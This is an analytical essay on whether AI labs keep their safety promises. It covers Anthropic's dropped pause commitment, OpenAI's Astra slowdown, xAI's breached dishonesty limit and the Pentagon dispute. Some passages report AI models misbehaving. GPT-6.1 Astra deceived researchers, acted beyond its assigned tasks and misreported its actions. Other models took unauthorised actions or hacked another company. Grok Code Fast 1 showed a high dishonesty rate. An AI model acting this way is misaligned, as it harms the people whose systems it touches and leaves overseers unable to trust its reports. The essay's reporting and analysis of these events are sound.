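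Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and then either paused or used the escape clause. Using the clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk, and they thought dropping the promise openly was more honest. They were less worried than others about the change because they had never thought a pause was likely.

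They still saw a loss, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and admitting high risk in a report while releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. They also feared that competitors would back away from pausing too, but without making the same disclosures.

Their strongest criticism is that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises. It could have set a minimum budget for its roadmap goals, for example, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither would have let a rival overtake it, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

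### The policy since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it to, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Another April revision tightened the rules by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic loosened a different rule and now has to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on December 2.

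Some of these revisions tightened the company's rules and others loosened them, as one would expect if the company were adjusting them honestly, but none restored the promise to pause.

Anthropic has a good record so far on its roadmap goals, though it chose and graded them itself. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set out to build an internal method that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but reported success in October 2026. This is evidence that public goals can get work done, as Karnofsky hoped. It doesn't show what Anthropic would do if meeting a goal meant falling behind a competitor.

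The old promise would soon have become hard to keep. In February, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. On November 10, less than nine months later, the company declared that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. The definition had changed in the meantime, but under the earlier policy a similar finding would probably have required Anthropic either to pause for a long time or to reach a level of security it did not think it could achieve in time.

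The current policy required nothing so drastic. At the end of that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a voluntary delay of at least six weeks.

The change damaged Anthropic's reputation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the time of that announcement, the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. In the cost model, this reputational loss R was evidently much smaller than the expected cost of a pause lasting years.

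### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI also made its safeguards depend on what competitors do. When it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly disclose any adjustment. It also promised not to add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

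This clause is broader than Anthropic's 2023 exception and resembles the 2024 footnote. Its conditions do limit OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI made this change openly, so anyone who read the framework could lower their expectations. The clause still gives every signatory of the Seoul commitments some reason to worry, because if several labs have such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

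### Two disputed readings

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated a "High" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group reads the framework as requiring safeguards for models with that rating, both against misuse by people and against the model itself acting on harmful goals, and says OpenAI had not put the second kind in place.

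OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. Its indirect tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the relevant passage didn't look ambiguous to him.

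OpenAI disclosed its reading in the model's system card. But it could have corrected the wording before the release, and it interpreted the ambiguity in its own favour on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. When a lab resolves an ambiguity for itself under competitive pressure, the ambiguity works much like an escape clause, except that outsiders find out about it only afterwards.

Google had a similar dispute that month over an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons longer about hard problems. The update greatly improved the model's results, but Google published no new safety report with it. Critics argued that such a large gain in ability called for a new assessment. Google treated the update as an improvement to a model it had already assessed.

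The rule is hard to apply because a lab can now make a model much more capable without training a new one. An upgrade may not need a report if the lab's promise covers each new model, but it probably does if the promise is about dangerous abilities. A lab that wanted to reassure the public would follow the stricter reading, particularly since writing a report is a much smaller burden than delaying a release.

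### A limit that xAI exceeded

The clearest failure to apply a stated limit involves xAI. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI could release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will state things it has reason to treat as false when a user pressures it. This limit was already generous. xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, with a published dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

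xAI explained that it expected people to use the model for programming and not as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. Dishonesty may well matter less in a coding tool, although a programmer also needs to know whether the tool has really fixed a bug. But the 50% limit did not distinguish coding models from chatbots, and xAI could have added an exception first. Because xAI published the figure itself, this was not a silent breach. It suggests that nobody at the company treated the number as a condition for release, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later concluded about xAI's thresholds in general.

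### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date." Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products." Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%.

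Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as the promise it had made the year before.

If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled its supply every year, it would have 4,000 units in all over four years. The earlier promise, a fifth of the original supply renewed each year, would come to 80 units, or 2% of the total, while the later one, a fifth of everything, would come to 800. The later promise therefore sounds ten times as generous, but it covers any work that OpenAI chooses to call safety, so outsiders can't check it.

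If Fortune's sources were right, this case is the closest of these to a silent breach. OpenAI had advertised the promise while recruiting for the team, and the public learned that something was wrong only after the team's leaders had left. People who joined because of the promise were in much the same position as those who joined OpenAI because of its founding statement on openness.

### Limits on military use

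In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policies, but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It did not draw attention to the change, which The Intercept reported two days later. OpenAI said it had wanted universal principles that were easier to remember and apply. It added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as its work with the Pentagon's research agency on tools to secure important software.

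The explanation is sincere but incomplete. A total ban would have excluded that kind of defensive work, but OpenAI could have added an exception for it. By December 2024 it had agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve systems for defending against drones.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google then published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

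Google announced its new principles publicly and gave a reason, so this too was an open revision. Its promise had lasted nearly seven years. Google had made it under pressure from its staff, which fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies follow through less often on commitments they make under threat. Neither company's change was inevitable, though. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on military use, the same week it dropped its promise to pause.

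### What would have given warning?

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Room in the wording | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Possibly years of delay | Broad escape clause from 2024 | Dispute over pushing the frontier |
| OpenAI: safeguards whatever rivals do | Sales lost to a less careful rival | OpenAI could rewrite the framework | Opposition to SB 1047 |
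| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Delay while a rival launched | Ambiguous, according to OpenAI | Opposition to SB 1047, then the clause on rivals |
| Google: safety reports | Small | Unclear whether upgrades count | Late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI: dishonesty below 50% | Delay to a coding model | No obvious exception | Missed deadline for its framework |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | A share of its scarcest resource | "Secured to date" | Secrecy about GPT-4, partly for competitive reasons |
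| OpenAI: no military use | Government work | OpenAI could rewrite the policy | Secrecy about GPT-4 |
| Google: no weapons | Military contracts | Stated willingness to adapt | Other work for the Pentagon |

A critic could find an earlier inconsistency for almost every row, and some of these are good evidence. OpenAI had already become less open for competitive reasons before it promised the computing power. Habryka's doubts about Anthropic also proved justified, though they arose from an earlier disagreement about safety, not from a double standard over copyright. But he and the employees who reassured him were judging the same company history, which was not enough at the time to settle who was right.

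Other warnings are weaker than they look. Google's 2018 principles said that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, so its cloud contracts with the Pentagon conflict less with its pledge on weapons than they seem to. OpenAI's private 2016 email about becoming less open would have been a useful warning to the researchers it recruited in 2023, but OpenAI didn't publish it until 2024.

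The difficulty of keeping a promise explains better than inconsistency which ones a single lab kept. Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard, which it said it could do alone and at reasonable cost. It dropped the levels above that, which it thought might require a pause of years, as we would expect from the argument from incentives. Any inconsistency in Anthropic's earlier positions was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

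The escape clauses were informative too, although Anthropic never used the one in its footnote. Karnofsky explained that invoking it would probably have alarmed nobody and would have taught other labs that they could scrap such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Anthropic instead used its general power to amend the policy, which had no conditions about rivals. A forecaster who read the footnote in October 2024 would have learned that Anthropic was already thinking about how it might not pause, but would have been too optimistic to assume that the footnote marked the limits of Anthropic's freedom.

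Cost is a weaker explanation for lapses that would have been easy to avoid. Google could have published a safety report for Deep Think with little effort, and xAI could have written an exception for coding models in an afternoon. In both cases, as in the studies of financial advisers, past lapses of the same kind were a better predictor. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and dozens of British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI had missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing its framework.

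It also matters how a lab abandons a promise. An open revision gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to react before the lab acts on it, while a silent breach leaves them relying on a promise that no longer holds. Both count as failures when judging whether a lab will withhold a dangerous model. But Anthropic should rate well above OpenAI for willingness to admit a change of course, based on how they handled their promises about the pause and computing power. SB 53 may push labs towards open revision, since it punishes breaches of a published framework but not public rewrites. However, it never covered Anthropic's promise to pause, which was not in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

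All eight cases in the table were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often inconsistent labs keep their promises. OpenAI's lobbying would look like an equally good warning whether the company later broke one promise in ten or nine in ten.

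## Promises the labs kept at a cost

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back models and delayed training, and Anthropic defied the Pentagon. These decisions are the best evidence against the view that competition always overrides a lab's promises. But for a sacrifice to show that a lab's promises bind it, the lab must have made the promise beforehand, lost something by keeping it, and been able to avoid it quietly. The evidence is also weaker if the lab gained something in return.

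### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified the safeguards and security standards the model would need.

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access. The framework required this slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, many Astra projects and OpenAI's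 largest planned training run were still paused. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, and began releasing the model on September 3, with its strongest hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers.

Most people would take "halt further development" to mean a complete stop, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new rules. OpenAI could reply that the framework required a halt only until it had specified the standards, and that it began listing them on the day of the announcement. OpenAI also had not yet formally rated Astra Critical. That reading of the promise is reasonable, though convenient. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the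 rewrite was still under way.

OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this pause followed the Hugging Face hack in July, which did not involve Astra. The pause was a response to an accident, so it shouldn't count as a second case of the framework binding the company.

OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the slowdown, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the released model's safeguards sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work.

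OpenAI could have tried to avoid all this by finding reasons to give Astra a lower rating, since it judged the model largely by its own tests. It also did not announce that it was using its escape clause about rivals. But quietly evading the framework would have been unusually risky that month. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, the White House knew that OpenAI planned to delay the release, and breaching the framework would also have violated California's SB 53.

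The company also stood to gain. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety. Announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its abilities.

### OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within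 what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

OpenAI had made only a general promise that covered this. In its framework, OpenAI says it won't deploy very capable models until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, whether from misuse or from the model itself. But the framework sets no minimum standard for honesty or for staying within bounds, so OpenAI was largely free to decide the model was good enough to deploy, perhaps with extra monitoring and a frank description of its faults.

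OpenAI withheld a model because of deception, even though it had published no numerical limit on dishonesty. xAI had published such a limit and released a model that exceeded it. Outsiders who compared only the wording of the two companies' frameworks would have expected xAI to be stricter.

OpenAI lost the sales and publicity a better model would have brought, in a month when it was competing closely with Anthropic. But it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it could stay competitive without the upgrade. Withholding the model also made some commercial sense. Businesses don't want an agent that uses their accounts without permission and then misreports what it did, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have been very expensive.

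In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it "peculiar that we even debate this." Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, because such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. His concern matters for forecasting because outsiders learned that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standard, but not exactly what the standard was, so they can't tell whether it would stop the next model.

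### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree.

Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. He also said that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, which would have threatened its dealings with the cloud companies that host Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

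Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures. She found that the government had probably punished the company illegally for expressing its views. But in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation the Pentagon had made under a different law. On September 3, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

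This case meets the conditions better than most. Anthropic had set the limits before the dispute, although they were rules for a customer and not a promise to withhold a dangerous model. It lost a contract by keeping them, and a rival immediately took the business. The threatened blacklisting could have cost it far more. Anthropic might have been able to back down unnoticed by accepting vague wording and interpreting it generously, since the public sees little of how the military uses AI. By late February, though, the argument was so public that its staff and customers would have noticed.

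Anthropic also gained from refusing. Claude became the top free app in Apple's American app store that weekend, and the company strengthened its reputation among people who worry about military AI. But it could hardly have counted on winning enough customers to make up for a government blacklist.

In the same week, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its leaders therefore kept one commitment and dropped another within days, which is hard to explain just by whether they are people who keep their word. They may have cared more about the military limits, or thought a pause lasting years would do more damage than a fight with the government.

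### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems. In June it released a safer version, a launch that an executive described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative". *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 but reserved the accompanying Mythos 5.1 for organisations it had picked.

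Anthropic stated in April that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Because Anthropic could have released the model without breaking any promise, the restriction is better evidence of caution than the Astra slowdown was, but it is not evidence that promises constrain what labs do.

The cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos to the general public, but selected customers could still use it and everyone else could buy other Claude models. Limiting access also makes a model harder to distil, which Anthropic had good reason to want, and a model that few people can use attracts a lot of attention. Anthropic may have restricted Mythos purely for safety, but because it also benefited, the decision is weaker evidence of its priorities than one that only lost it money.

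### The six-week delay

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In the sequel, on November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

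Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January because it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

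He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each AI model helps build a better one. Anthropic is adopting it as an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put both measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

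The shorter measure could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

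These estimates measure how much AI development slows worldwide, not how far Anthropic falls back relative to its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay could use up half its lead while hardly changing when someone builds a dangerous system. Anthropic may also be able to use the six weeks for security and alignment work, even if progress elsewhere barely slows.

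Investors don't seem to have expected a large loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and the essay also proposed legislation, but the price should have fallen if investors thought the delay would cost billions.

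Outsiders also don't know what Anthropic would otherwise have done. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic had not published a start date, so it could probably have begun in November without criticism. That counts in its favour if the delay is real, but also makes the delay hard to check.

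### Would this change a sceptic's mind?

Months before the delay, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he feared Anthropic would use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead, however great the risk, if stopping would hurt it a lot. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly."

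The November delay probably doesn't meet that standard. Six weeks is short compared with the years of delay Anthropic had feared under its old policy, and the company kept selling its models and doing other research. The delay would come closer if Anthropic extended it past January because its safeguards weren't ready, and a rival overtook the company in the meantime.

Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) responded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to Amodei's claim that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice. This mixed assessment of the company's record was not the admission he had promised.

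Häggström (2026) was harsher, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* likened the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But a measure far too small to make AI safe can still show that a company will accept some loss. That willingness bears on whether the company's promises are credible, while the measure's effect on safety does not.

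### Keeping a promise or deciding well

| Decision | Earlier promise | Main cost | Could the lab have quietly avoided it? | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra | Explicit | Weeks of delay, extra computing | Perhaps, but at legal risk | Reputation before a share offering |
| OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra | General, with no pass mark | A better product | Probably | Avoiding a costly incident |
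| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | Limits on a customer's use | A contract and a blacklisting | Hard once the dispute was public | Customers and goodwill |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | None that required it | Sales to the public | Yes | Publicity, protection from copying |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | A general call to slow down | Part of its lead | Yes | Reputation |

Only the Astra slowdown clearly followed from an earlier promise to hold back a dangerous model. In the other cases, except perhaps the Pentagon dispute, the company mostly did what its leaders thought was right at the time. Such decisions are welcome, but a promise is supposed to hold even when the leaders' judgement changes. Mowshowitz drew the same distinction when he credited Anthropic for its stand against the Pentagon, putting more hope in a lab taking a stand now than in its assurance that it will take one later.

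The labs' training pauses in the summer of 2026 suggest that promises may have mattered less than circumstances. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a British government test. OpenAI still had a promise to halt development at a danger threshold, while Anthropic had dropped its equivalent in February yet paused for at least as long.

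Both labs had just been frightened by their own models, and each could see the other slowing down. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. A lab loses less ground by pausing when its rivals pause too. The labs' behaviour fits the stag hunt, a game in which each player cooperates as long as the other does, but it doesn't show that either lab would have stopped if the other had continued. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down."

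A better test of whether promises constrain a lab would be a case in which its leaders thought a model was safe enough to release but waited because they had said they would. None of these decisions clearly fits that description. OpenAI may have thought slowing Astra was wise regardless of its framework, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as prudent rather than obligatory.

The Astra slowdown should still raise an outsider's estimate somewhat. Suppose that 90% of reliable labs and 60% of unreliable ones would have slowed down under so much legal and public scrutiny. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 40% forecast that a lab will keep an expensive promise to 50%. If OpenAI had acted in secret, with no law behind its framework and no recent accident, far fewer unreliable labs would have done the same, and the estimate would rise much more.

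OpenAI and Anthropic made all five of these decisions, and they are also two of the companies with the longest lists of documented inconsistencies. They still accepted some losses for safety. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that a lab that bends its principles over copyright or lobbying would never accept losses for safety.
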